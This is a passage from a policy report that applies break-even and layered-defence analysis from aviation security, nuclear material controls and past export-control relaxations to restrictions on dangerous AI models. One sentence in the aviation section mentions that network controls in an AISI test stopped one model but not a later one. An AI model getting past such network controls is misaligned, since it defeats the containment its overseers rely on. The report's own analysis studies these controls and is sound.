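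They calculated what would happen if the true figure were 5%. The share of bombings that all 18 layers together would prevent falls only from 93.1% to 90.6%, which they present as evidence that the system is robust. But the share that succeeds rises from 6.9% to 9.4%, an increase of over a third. That would mean few additional successful bombings if attempts are very rare, but many if they became common.

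The covert tests didn't cover the whole system, because the testers didn't have to avoid the police or build a working bomb. In the model, 35% of bombs fail to go off and half of aircraft survive an explosion, so a passenger who gets a bomb past every security measure has about a one-in-three chance of bringing down the aircraft. The tests show that one layer was weak, but the other layers make that weakness less likely to lead to the loss of an aircraft.

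### What governments relaxed, and why

The case for cutting a layer was strongest for the marshals, but the US government increased their funding. Their federal budget rose from $719 million in 2007 to $950 million in 2011, even though airlines had to fit hardened doors by April 2003. Australia seems to have gone further in the direction the model suggests. After it improved screening and fitted stronger doors, there was little intelligence about which flights were at risk, and marshals flew at random or guarded important passengers. According to a January 2008 newspaper headline cited by Stewart and Mueller, an overhaul had cut the force by a third.

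Governments have mostly relaxed the measures that passengers notice. In RAND's illustrative examples, security reduces the value of the aviation system by up to 0.8% (AINonline, 2012). The US Federal Aviation Administration valued the system and the business that depends on it at $1 trillion a year. A 0.8% loss would therefore be $8 billion a year, more than twice the $3.5 billion that checkpoints cost in 2016.

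Trusted-traveller lanes, such as TSA's PreCheck, give vetted passengers lighter screening. A terrorist could pose as a trusted traveller, but RAND found that security can improve even if some do, as long as enough people join and TSA spends the savings on screening everyone else more thoroughly. Stewart and Mueller estimate that when half of passengers use PreCheck, the checkpoint's chance of stopping a bomber falls by nearly 40% in the fast lane and rises by almost 30% elsewhere. If that chance starts at 25%, it becomes about 15% in the fast lane and 32% elsewhere. On these figures, the scheme improves security unless more than about 43% of attackers get into the fast lane. If TSA kept the savings, the chance in the other lanes would stay at 25%, and even one attacker in the fast lane would make security worse than it was without the scheme.

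Developers of gated cyber programmes face the same choice. Giving vetted professionals looser filters can still reduce misuse overall, even if a few impostors get through, as long as the developer uses the effort it saves to check other users more closely.

The United States stopped requiring passengers to remove their shoes in July 2025, nearly two decades after making it a general rule. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said better technology and TSA's multiple layers of security made the change safe, and that queues would be shorter. Better checkpoint scanners, unlike cockpit doors, replace a shoe search because they are meant to detect the same bombs. Replacing the search with scanners is closer to an AI developer improving its filter than to a society becoming harder to attack.

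Officials can also tighten airport security again after relaxing it. Some British regional airports dropped the 100-millilitre limit on liquids after installing new scanners, but in June 2024 the government reimposed it while work on the equipment continued. In July 2025, Edinburgh and Birmingham airports began to allow containers of up to two litres. Reimposing the limit inconvenienced passengers somewhat, but it was possible, whereas published model weights could not be recalled.

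Removing a measure is politically risky, which may explain why the marshals survived. According to Security Magazine's account of the RAND report, officials fear the consequences if an attack follows the removal of even a wasteful measure. Stewart and Mueller estimated in earlier work that a very risk-averse decision-maker would have a 48% chance of preferring to keep the marshals even if the attack probability were only 1% a year. Officials also lacked good figures to base a cut on. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised TSA for having no coherent system for analysing the cost and effectiveness of its measures, according to the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough*, by Mueller.

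### How much is judgement

Hijackings are too rare for anyone to measure how many a particular layer prevents. Stewart and Mueller admit that their estimates are uncertain and subjective. For the 2018 model, they described each layer's chances in words and then converted the words to numbers, so "probably not" became 25% and "chances about even" became 50%. Break-even analysis does not require a guess at the attack rate, but it still requires a guess about each layer.

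The assumption that layers fail independently matters as much as the individual guesses. Eleven weak layers that each stop 10% of attempts stop 69% together if their failures are unrelated. If the same attackers get past all eleven, perhaps because they have no criminal record and carry no metal, the layers together stop only 10%. The marshals would then be nearly three times as valuable, but they would still break even only if there were about 1.3 attempts a year. The conclusion about marshals therefore holds under very different guesses, but conclusions about measures closer to the break-even point are less secure.

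Deterrence is a more serious gap, because the possibility of a marshal on any flight could discourage hijackers even from targeting flights without one. The Government Accountability Office criticised TSA for being unable to evaluate deterrence. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (2018) looked for evidence of it in jihadist message boards and seized documents, but it used a convenience sample, and people who post about attacks may not resemble those who carry them out.

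Other critics argue that probabilities suit storms better than terrorist attacks, because terrorists choose their attacks after seeing the defences. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists plan poorly and learn slowly, and they cite interviews and court records from Britain and Spain. This reply is much weaker for AI misuse, because a capable model could help such people with planning and technique.

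### Applying the method to AI

The method is useful for AI because it estimates how much a layer adds to those already in place. In the earlier calculation, DNA screening at 80% coverage lets 22% of dangerous orders through. Suppose a filter on a biology model would stop half of the remaining attackers, at a cost of $50 million a year in lost research, and that an attack would cost $10 billion (all three figures are invented). The filter then stops 11% of all attempts and pays for itself if there is at least one attempt every 22 years. If screening coverage rises to 95%, only 8% of orders get through, so the filter stops 4% of attempts and pays for itself only if there is at least one every eight years. A regulator can therefore calculate how much more common attempts would have to be to justify keeping the access restriction after the target has been hardened.

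The cockpit door has no close equivalent in AI. Any hijacker who wants to fly the aircraft has to get through it, and one regulator could order every airline to replace it. Airlines had about 15 months from the new standard in January 2002 to fit new doors to more than 6,000 aircraft. A country's hospitals, water companies and software maintainers have thousands of entry points and no common regulator. Even 15 months would be too slow if open-weight models match a restricted model within four to seven months.

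The threat to aircraft also changes slowly. A door that stopped a strong man in 2003 will probably stop one in 2026, so an estimate of its effectiveness stays useful for decades. The network controls in AISI's Zero Energy test stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so an estimate made with the older model would have been badly wrong within months. Anyone applying break-even analysis to AI would have to repeat it for each major model release.

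Cyberattacks are easier to analyse in this way than hijackings because they are common. Insurers and regulators could compare break-ins at hospitals with and without a given defence, and replace some of the guesses with measurements. Biological attacks are as rare as hijackings, so estimates for them will still rest largely on judgement.

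## Nuclear security: material controls, guards and border detection compared

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, but governments have spent decades building layers of defence against nuclear terrorism, and specialists have disagreed about which layer should get additional funding. The early layers limit who can get the material for a bomb, much as access restrictions limit who can get a dangerous AI model. The later layers, like hardening, are meant to stop or limit an attack by people who already have the material.

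### Five layers and their rules

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least a fifth of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Making either takes large industrial plants that no terrorist group could build, so a group has to get material that a state has already made.

| Layer | Who sets the rules | How binding they are |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on making and holding bomb material | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; national policy | Most countries have promised not to build bombs, but no treaty caps their civilian stocks |
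| Accounting | Safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Binding, with inspections, in countries without nuclear weapons; mostly voluntary in nuclear-armed ones |
| Physical protection of sites | Amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material; IAEA guidance; national regulators | The convention binds its parties in general terms, the guidance is advice, and a regulator's rules bind its own operators |
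| Detection at borders | National customs agencies | A 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to have effective border controls but sets no standard for detectors |
| Response | National police and emergency services | Almost wholly national, though parties to the convention promise to help recover stolen material |

The original convention mainly covered international shipments. The amendment, in force since 2016, also requires countries to protect material at home, but each country decides how many guards and fences that takes. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), 47 countries have yet to ratify the amendment. A site's security therefore depends mostly on its country's regulator.

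### Bunn's model, step by step

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn (2006) divided a plot into stages and put a number on each. His example assumes two groups capable of attempting nuclear terrorism, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. In the model, a group can get nuclear material in four ways.

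| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to 20%. A group with material then has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating that bomb. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that one attempt ends in an explosion:

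*0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056*

With 0.6 attempts a year, each with a 5.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)<sup>0.6</sup>, or 3.4%, a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss was $1.17 trillion a decade.

Bunn called these inputs plausible, but several are open to doubt. There were three to six known attempts to get material in the previous fifteen years, which suggests a rate of 10% to 20% a year for each group. At 15%, the ten-year risk falls to 16%. Bunn kept his higher figure in case some attempts had gone undetected. He also conceded that the figures for black-market purchases and the choice of a state supplier might be too high. None of the known cases of stolen material seemed to involve a real buyer.

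Twenty years have now passed without an attack. Bunn's inputs implied about a 50% chance of that, so the record does little to refute them, though it better fits lower estimates, such as the 1% ten-year risk that some analysts gave at the time.

### Where an improvement pays most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each layer matters. The first row is Bunn's baseline. The sixth and seventh rows are his example of better security at the sites that hold the material. Only the seventh includes the effect of that security on how often groups try to get it.

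| Change | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Halve the success of outsider theft | 27% |
| Halve the success of insider theft | 23% |
| Halve the success of black-market purchases | 25% |
| Halve the success of getting material from a state | 29% |
| Halve both kinds of theft and cut black-market success by 40% | 17% |
| The same, and groups also try 20% less often | 14% |
| Halve the chance of building a working bomb | 16% |
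| Halve the chance of delivering it | 16% |

Halving the chance that a group can build or deliver a bomb reduces the risk more than halving its chance of getting material by any one route, because every plot has to do both, however the group got its material. Measures against building or delivery work like the general measure in the three-site example, which protected every site at once. Guards at reactors affect only theft and, more slowly, the supply to the black market.

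A group can also change routes. If better staff vetting halved the success rate of insider theft, the groups that would have tried it might turn to the black market, and the risk would fall to 25% instead of 23%. Bunn expects terrorists to choose the route most likely to work, so protecting one route has limited value unless protection of the others also improves. Better security at the source can protect them all, because insiders, outsiders and black-market sellers mostly get material from the same sites.

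Bunn also modeled a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the success of the rest by 40%. He reports that the risk falls threefold, to 9.4%. However, he applies the 40% cut to the yearly risk (0.034) instead of the chance that one attempt succeeds (0.056). Correcting this gives a risk of about 15%, so the policy does about as well as better site security, rather than clearly better.

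The formula therefore does not favour security at the source, and Bunn's preference for it depends on how hard each halving is to achieve. Governments know exactly where the material is until it is stolen, after which it could be anywhere, and enough for a bomb would fit in a briefcase. Some research reactors fuelled with HEU had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, so a modest sum could improve their security a great deal. To match the 14% in the table, border detection and other late measures would have to stop about 55% of the plots that now get through, which Bunn thought would be very hard along thousands of kilometres of unguarded frontier.

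Bunn named two limits on cheap upgrades. Attackers may respond by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and a site that has to withstand a large, well-armed team needs expensive security. Police and intelligence work helps because a large conspiracy is easier to discover before an attack. Bunn calls such work complementary to better site security, and each does seem to make the other more valuable. Strong guards can force attackers to bring twenty people, which makes the plot easier for informers to expose. A site can manage with guards who can stop five attackers if the police have a good chance of catching a team of twenty.

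### Levi's case for imperfect layers

Levi (2007), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, argued that a nuclear plot has to succeed at every stage, from getting the material to setting off the bomb, while the defenders need to stop it only once. He was reversing the IRA's 1984 warning to Margaret Thatcher, after its bomb failed to kill her, that it had to be lucky only once and she had to be lucky always. According to the Wilson Center, where he presented the book, Levi argued that small increases in the odds of failure at each stage can together cut the risk substantially.

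Bunn's numbers support this. Making acquisition, building and delivery each a fifth less likely to succeed lowers the ten-year risk to 16%, the same as halving the chance of success at one stage. Making all three smaller improvements also avoids having to know in advance which stage a particular group will find hardest. William Potter, reviewing the book in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, credited Levi with neither exaggerating the threat nor discounting it.

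Weak layers can also help each other. Guards who can't stop a theft may still raise the alarm, and customs officers who know that material is missing can search far more thoroughly than they could every day. Suppose officers would find stolen material 10% of the time on an ordinary day and 40% of the time after a warning (invented figures). Material accounting that quickly reveals a loss would then make border checks up to four times as likely to find the material. If detectors could not pick up the material at all, a warning would help much less.

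Levi and Bunn both wanted border detectors to continue, but they disagree about how much to expect from a late layer of defense. Levi's argument holds only if the border stops perhaps a fifth of plots, and whether it can depends on the equipment.

### What the border monitors can detect

In October 2002 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began installing radiation portal monitors, large fixed detectors that lorries and containers pass through at ports and land crossings. By December 2005 it had installed 670 of a planned 3,034. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the programme was behind schedule and its cost was uncertain.

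The monitors detect radiation but can't identify its source, so the natural radiation from ceramic tiles can set one off. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) reports that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had up to about 600 innocent alarms a day, and that officers had to investigate each one. Making the monitors less sensitive would reduce these alarms, but the monitors would then miss more highly enriched uranium, whose radiation is weak.

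HEU is also easy to hide. DHS officials acknowledged that such monitors can detect certain nuclear materials only when they have little or no shielding. Plutonium and medical isotopes give a stronger signal, so the monitors detect them better. The Energy Department had set the alarm threshold by assuming light shielding. Its officials told GAO that they had based this on what the monitors could detect and had not analysed what smugglers could do.

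DHS hoped to replace many of the monitors with a new type that could identify the source. GAO estimated that each new monitor would cost about $822,000 over its life, compared with $308,000 for the old type, and that the whole plan would cost about $2 billion. In tests, the new monitors did better when the shielding roughly matched the official assumption. With slightly less shielding both types often found the material, and with slightly more both had difficulty. The testers didn't try moderate shielding because neither type could have detected material behind it. GAO doubted that such a small gain justified the cost, and a senior DHS official later told Defense Daily that the department probably wouldn't buy the new monitors.

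A second attempt to replace the monitors did little better. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) found that the replacements were more than three years late. In tests they produced more nuisance alarms than the monitors already at the ports, although reducing those alarms was a main reason for buying them. DHS has since dropped the second phase of the purchase. It expects most of the old monitors to last until at least 2030 with good maintenance, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Finds That Legacy RPMs, With Proper Maintenance, Can Last Until 2030*.

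X-ray scanners should complement radiation monitors by covering their main gap, since lead that hides uranium from a monitor shows up on an X-ray as a suspiciously dense object. But the two machines interfere with each other. Partly for that reason, the customs agency had installed only 50 of the 150 large scanners it bought between 2020 and 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. GAO reports that DHS plans to start testing a remedy at a border crossing by the end of 2026 and, if it works, to begin installing it in 2028.

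Even poor monitors can pass a cost-benefit test when the possible loss is this large. On Bunn's baseline, a $2 billion programme pays for itself if it cuts the world's ten-year risk by about 0.2%. If the risk is only 1% a decade, the programme has to cut it by 5%. The required cut is somewhat larger in practice, because American monitors protect mainly the United States and a group that fears them may bomb another country instead. A programme that passes this test can still be a poor use of the next $2 billion if the same money would remove more risk at a badly guarded reactor.

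### Taking the material away

Governments can also remove the material from a site, or convert a research reactor to run on low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a practical bomb. In May 2026 the United States announced that it had removed the last 13.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a closed research reactor in Venezuela. The uranium had been surplus since the reactor's research ended in 1991. American teams shipped it out less than six weeks after first visiting the site, according to Asianet Newsable's *US successfully removes all highly enriched uranium from Venezuela*. RTTNews' *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026) reports that the operation finished more than two years ahead of the original plan.

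Since 1996 American programmes have removed more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries, or confirmed its disposal. That is well under 1% of the world's stock. But in Bunn's model the number of weak sites matters more than the amount of material, and each removal eliminates one of those sites for good. A site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

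Removing the uranium also replaces guards in the strict sense, because once it has gone, more guards at the Venezuelan reactor would do nothing to prevent nuclear theft. However, both measures apply at the source, so this is not a case of replacement between source and border measures.

### Did anyone relax control because detection improved?

No government appears to have loosened its control of bomb material because border detection improved. This is weak evidence that loosening control would be a mistake, since detection was never good enough for the question to arise. A country whose monitors could reliably find shielded uranium might have decided differently.

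Controls at the source have nevertheless weakened, for other reasons. The 2023 edition of NTI's index recorded the first fall in the median score of countries with weapons-usable material, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. The 2026 edition reports a dramatic deterioration in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of that material. Russia has suspended international cooperation and is producing more material. The United States has also suspended cooperation, but its score fell mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost some of its independence. The US fall was the largest for any country between two editions. Plutonium stocks are growing in countries that reprocess spent reactor fuel.

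NTI's scores measure laws, institutions and commitments more than whether a thief could get in, so a falling score doesn't mean that any particular site has fewer guards. NTI also reports that twelve countries have improved their own security and helped others. It sees two chances for wider agreement, as the IAEA is about to revise its main security guidance and a review conference on the amended convention is due in 2027.

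The American detection layer weakened in the same period. Congress broke up the DHS office that ran it, and the customs agency took over the monitors. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks the transfer was sensible but expects the department's work on weapons of mass destruction to lose influence. If governments treated the layers as substitutes, a decline in one would have prompted more effort on the other, but both weakened at once.

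### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bunn's four routes have close parallels for a restricted AI model. Outsiders can hack the developer and steal the model's weights, an employee can leak them, and criminals can buy access through a vetted customer's account. Another developer can also publish an equivalent model, which parallels a state handing over material. As long as the weights exist only on a developer's servers, the developer knows where they are, so Bunn's main argument for guarding the source fully applies.

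Publication removes that advantage. If a government put bomb material on open sale in Bunn's model, every attempt to acquire it would succeed and the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to 86%. Better guards elsewhere would not lower it. Halving the chance of turning the material into a bomb would then cut the risk by 27 percentage points, twice the reduction in the baseline. Later layers of defense become more valuable when control at the source fails, as the formula for two barriers also implies.

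Theft of an AI model is harder to detect and reverse than theft of nuclear material because the model can be copied. If a thief takes a kilogram of uranium, an inventory check can show the loss, police can recover the metal, and the thief can't sell the same kilogram twice. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check finds nothing missing. The thief can share the copy with any number of people over the internet, across borders and without passing a detector, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The closest equivalent to a portal monitor for AI misuse is the screening of DNA orders, because the attacker still needs something physical.

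Highly enriched uranium stays scarce for longer than an AI model's capabilities do. Enriching uranium still takes an industrial-scale effort, so the highly enriched uranium in Venezuela was as worth protecting in 2026 as in 1991, whereas other developers may catch up with an AI model within months. Proposals for AI nonproliferation compare uranium with chips, which are a better match for it than model weights are.

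The number of attackers differs as well. Bunn assumed two groups and 0.6 attempts a year, so cutting the chance that each attempt succeeds could plausibly mean no attack ever happens. With a hundred times as many attempts, there would be a 97% chance of at least one success in a year, and halving the chance of success at any one stage would lower that only to 82%. Cybercriminals make far more attempts than that. A government can't expect any combination of early layers to prevent all their attacks, so it has to rely on backups and segmented networks to limit the damage, in a way that nuclear planners never rely on the response to a bomb.

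Biological misuse is closer to the nuclear case. Capable attackers are probably few, one success could be catastrophic, and defences after a release are slow and incomplete, so Bunn's reasons for spending first at the source apply better here. They apply to whatever is still scarce. If the model's weights are already public, that may be the DNA, the laboratory or the pathogen itself.

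## Why past technology controls were relaxed

Governments and companies have relaxed many controls on risky technology. These cases are better than nuclear security for testing whether access loosens once defences mature. The eight cases below range from genetic engineering in the 1970s to sales of AI chips to China in 2026.

Five things might explain why a control was relaxed. Defences may have matured enough that misuse would do less harm. The same technology may have become available elsewhere, which export officials call foreign availability. Companies may have pressed for permission to sell the technology. New evidence may have shown that the risk was smaller than people feared. Or someone may have challenged the control in court.

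| Control, and when it was relaxed | Matured defences | Available elsewhere | Commercial pressure | Smaller risk | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1978–82 | – | – | Part | Main | – |
| Computer exports, 1993–2002 | – | Main | Main | – | – |
| Satellite image resolution, 1994–2020 | – | Main | Main | – | – |
| Encryption exports, 1996–2000 | – | Main | Main | – | Part |
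| GPS degradation, 2000 | Part | Part | Main | Part | – |
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | – | Part | – | Main | – |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | – | – | Main | – | – |
| H200 chip sales to China, 2026 | – | Part | Main | – | – |

"Main" marks a driver that officials or later accounts treat as central, and "part" marks one that contributed. Another reader might assign a few of these labels differently, but the first column would still be almost empty. Matured defences played a part in only one of the eight cases, the GPS decision, where they were one reason among several. Commercial pressure appears in seven cases and availability elsewhere in six.

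### The GPS signal

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast one signal for everyone and an encrypted one for the US military. The Defense Department used to add an error to the public signal to keep enemies from aiming weapons with it. This feature, called selective availability, could make a receiver's calculated position wrong by 100 metres. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced that it would end at midnight.

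In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) gave transport safety, science and commerce as the main reasons for the decision. He also cited threat assessments predicting minimal impact on national security, and said the United States had shown that it could deny GPS signals region by region. A military that can block the public signal where it is fighting has less need to degrade it worldwide.

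In 1995 a committee of the National Academies proposed that US forces jam the public GPS signal in a war zone and navigate by the encrypted one. This required receivers that could lock on to the encrypted signal without first finding the public one, and the committee thought these could be in use soon if funded. In its *1996 GPS Policy* (1996), the U.S. government promised to stop degrading the public signal within ten years, with yearly reviews from 2000, and to give the armed forces time and resources to prepare. A regulator who wanted to lift an AI restriction once defences were ready could likewise set a final date, provide for preparations and hold yearly reviews.

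By then, the error that the US government deliberately added to civilian GPS signals had nearly stopped working as a control. As the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains, receivers could cancel the error with corrections broadcast from ground stations. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building networks of these stations, so the government was paying both to add the error and to remove it. The council's committee expected these networks to be more accurate than GPS without the error. Russia's GLONASS satellites would soon be as accurate as GPS without the error.

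Money was also at stake. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) forecast that the market for GPS applications would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. A study for Congress, reported by Lopez, found that the degradation made foreign governments reluctant to rely on the system. Many observers had expected the change in 2003 or 2004, and Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) collected three more theories about why it came sooner. Clinton might have wanted to discourage Europe from building its own satellites, to help American negotiators at a conference on radio frequencies, or to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. Regional denial probably answered the military's objection, but the demand for change had other sources. It is unclear whether Clinton would have acted in 2000 without regional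 denial.

The US government stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000 but kept the ability to resume. In 2007 the Air Force still planned to build that ability into its next generation of satellites, and an advisory board objected that this bred mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. That September the government decided to buy the satellites without it, which made the decision of 2000 permanent, according to the official GPS website's page *Selective Availability*.

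### Encryption, computers and satellite images

In the mid-1990s American companies could generally export encryption software only with 40-bit keys, which a student with a network of ordinary computers could break in a few hours. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the government then allowed longer keys in stages. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to almost any country after one technical review.

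Officials described the change as a balance between commerce, privacy, national security and law enforcement. They also asked Congress for $80 million for an FBI unit to help investigators with encrypted evidence. The unit is the closest this case comes to a matured defence, but officials changed the rules before it had proved itself.

In their history of the dispute, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau trace the new rules to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. The industry could point to foreign rivals. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government also faced a lawsuit from Daniel Bernstein, who had sued as a graduate student for the right to publish his encryption code. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech.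 The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the new rules came out before it did, so the lawsuit put pressure on the government but did not compel the change.

Encryption protects hospitals and banks as well as criminals, so the 1990s limits on exporting strong encryption weakened hardening, and lifting them was a defensive measure. Some of the damage lasted long after the limits ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak "export" keys of the 1990s, because the software still supported them. An AI restriction that made defenders settle for weaker tools could also leave vulnerabilities that outlast it.

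Computer export controls are the best-documented case, because the law required the president to justify each change and GAO to check the justification. The United States required a licence to export computers above a set speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that presidents had revised the limits seven times since 1993 and raised them nearly a thousandfold. Each time they argued that slower machines had become too common to control. The limit followed the frontier, in Toner's terms, even though a given weapons calculation needed no more computing power in 2002 than in 1993.

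The auditors doubted the main argument for a decade.

- The 1996 relaxation rested on a Stanford University study, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) says lacked evidence that the machines were available worldwide. The Energy Department finished its own study of how such computers could help design nuclear weapons in June 1998, two years after the change, according to GAO's testimony that September.
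- For the limits of July 1999, GAO couldn't assess the justification, because officials had not defined the terms on which it depended.
- GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 change inadequately justified too.
- The January 2002 change more than doubled the limit, from 85,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations a second. Officials named ten companies that would soon sell machines of that speed. GAO asked all ten, and only one was making them.

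The 2002 relaxation of export controls on high-performance computers began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. The State Department defended the decision by arguing that countries could link small computers together to match a large one, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that such clusters were not comparable. This evidence suggests that commodity hardware weakened the control, but later and less completely than officials claimed. In 2006 the government adopted a new measure of speed, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the reasoning did not meet the legal requirements.

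Limits on satellite images were also relaxed, with less argument. From 1994 American companies could get licences to sell images with detail down to about one metre. Regulators lowered the limit to half a metre and then, in June 2014, allowed DigitalGlobe to sell images with detail of 25 centimetres. Rules issued in 2020 removed the limits for any company whose images were much like those that foreign or other unlicensed sources already sold. Officials said they wanted to keep American companies competitive, and DigitalGlobe had been asking for looser limits. The government kept the power to limit images of a particular area from the most capable systems in an emergency, much as it can deny GPS in one region. It had held such a power since the 1990s, so this can't explain the timing of the changes.

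### When the risk looked smaller

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease, so they paused certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the next February to discuss safeguards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the results into rules for the research it funded. Laboratories had to contain risky experiments with both physical barriers and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

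The rules let researchers trade physical containment against the use of weakened strains. For DNA from primates, a laboratory could use either the strictest physical containment with a weakened strain, or the next strictest with a strain whose weakness further tests had confirmed. Official rules rarely specify how much of one safeguard can replace another, but these did from the start.

NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in December 1978 and several more times by 1982, until most experiments needed only ordinary good practice. The main reason was that the danger seemed smaller, not that the weakened bacteria had improved. A 1977 workshop concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ. In 1979 government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The historian Susan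 Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, accepts that such evidence existed but gives more weight to biologists' wish to avoid legislation and to industry's growing interest. She also notes that the workshop addressed epidemics more than the danger to laboratory workers.

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 was the first well-known staged release of an AI model. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, saying the full one could help people produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, it said, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. At least five other groups had told it they had reproduced the model, and two graduate students had published their own copy.

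OpenAI released a program that detected about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, but said that this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone. It hoped that publishing the model would help researchers build better detectors, so it did not make better defences a condition of release. GPT-2 was far less capable than the models of 2026, so the lack of harm from its release is weak evidence about what happens when a developer publishes a model that can write exploits.

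### AI chips since 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the bureau that runs US export controls, says that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, adds that industry and allied governments had protested. Since the main requirements never took effect, the case can't show how well they would have worked.

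The second relaxation concerned the H200, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials, whose default had been to refuse a licence, would now judge each application separately.

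Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. These conditions limit who gets computing power and how much. They don't make American hospitals or power companies harder to attack, and BIS doesn't claim in the rule that such targets have become harder to attack. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, justified the rule in a statement published with it, saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

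Nvidia's lobbying seems to have mattered at least as much. The company mainly argues that keeping it out of China gives its rival Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks. It is an argument about future availability elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's chief lawyer, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia the draft conditions, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). The summary doesn't establish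 whether officials adopted any of the edits.

| Date | What happened to H200 sales |
|---|---|
| By May 2026 | BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, of 3.4 million requested |
| 14 July | Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 had been minimal |
| August | The first deliveries arrived under China's own import licences |
| Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation |
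| 17 November | Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them |

Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* gives the approval figures, and AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports Kessler's testimony. Much of the delay came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipments, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, and Nvidia hasn't explained its decision. As of early December 2026, American rules still allow the sales, but Nvidia has halted them.

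### What eight cases can and can't show

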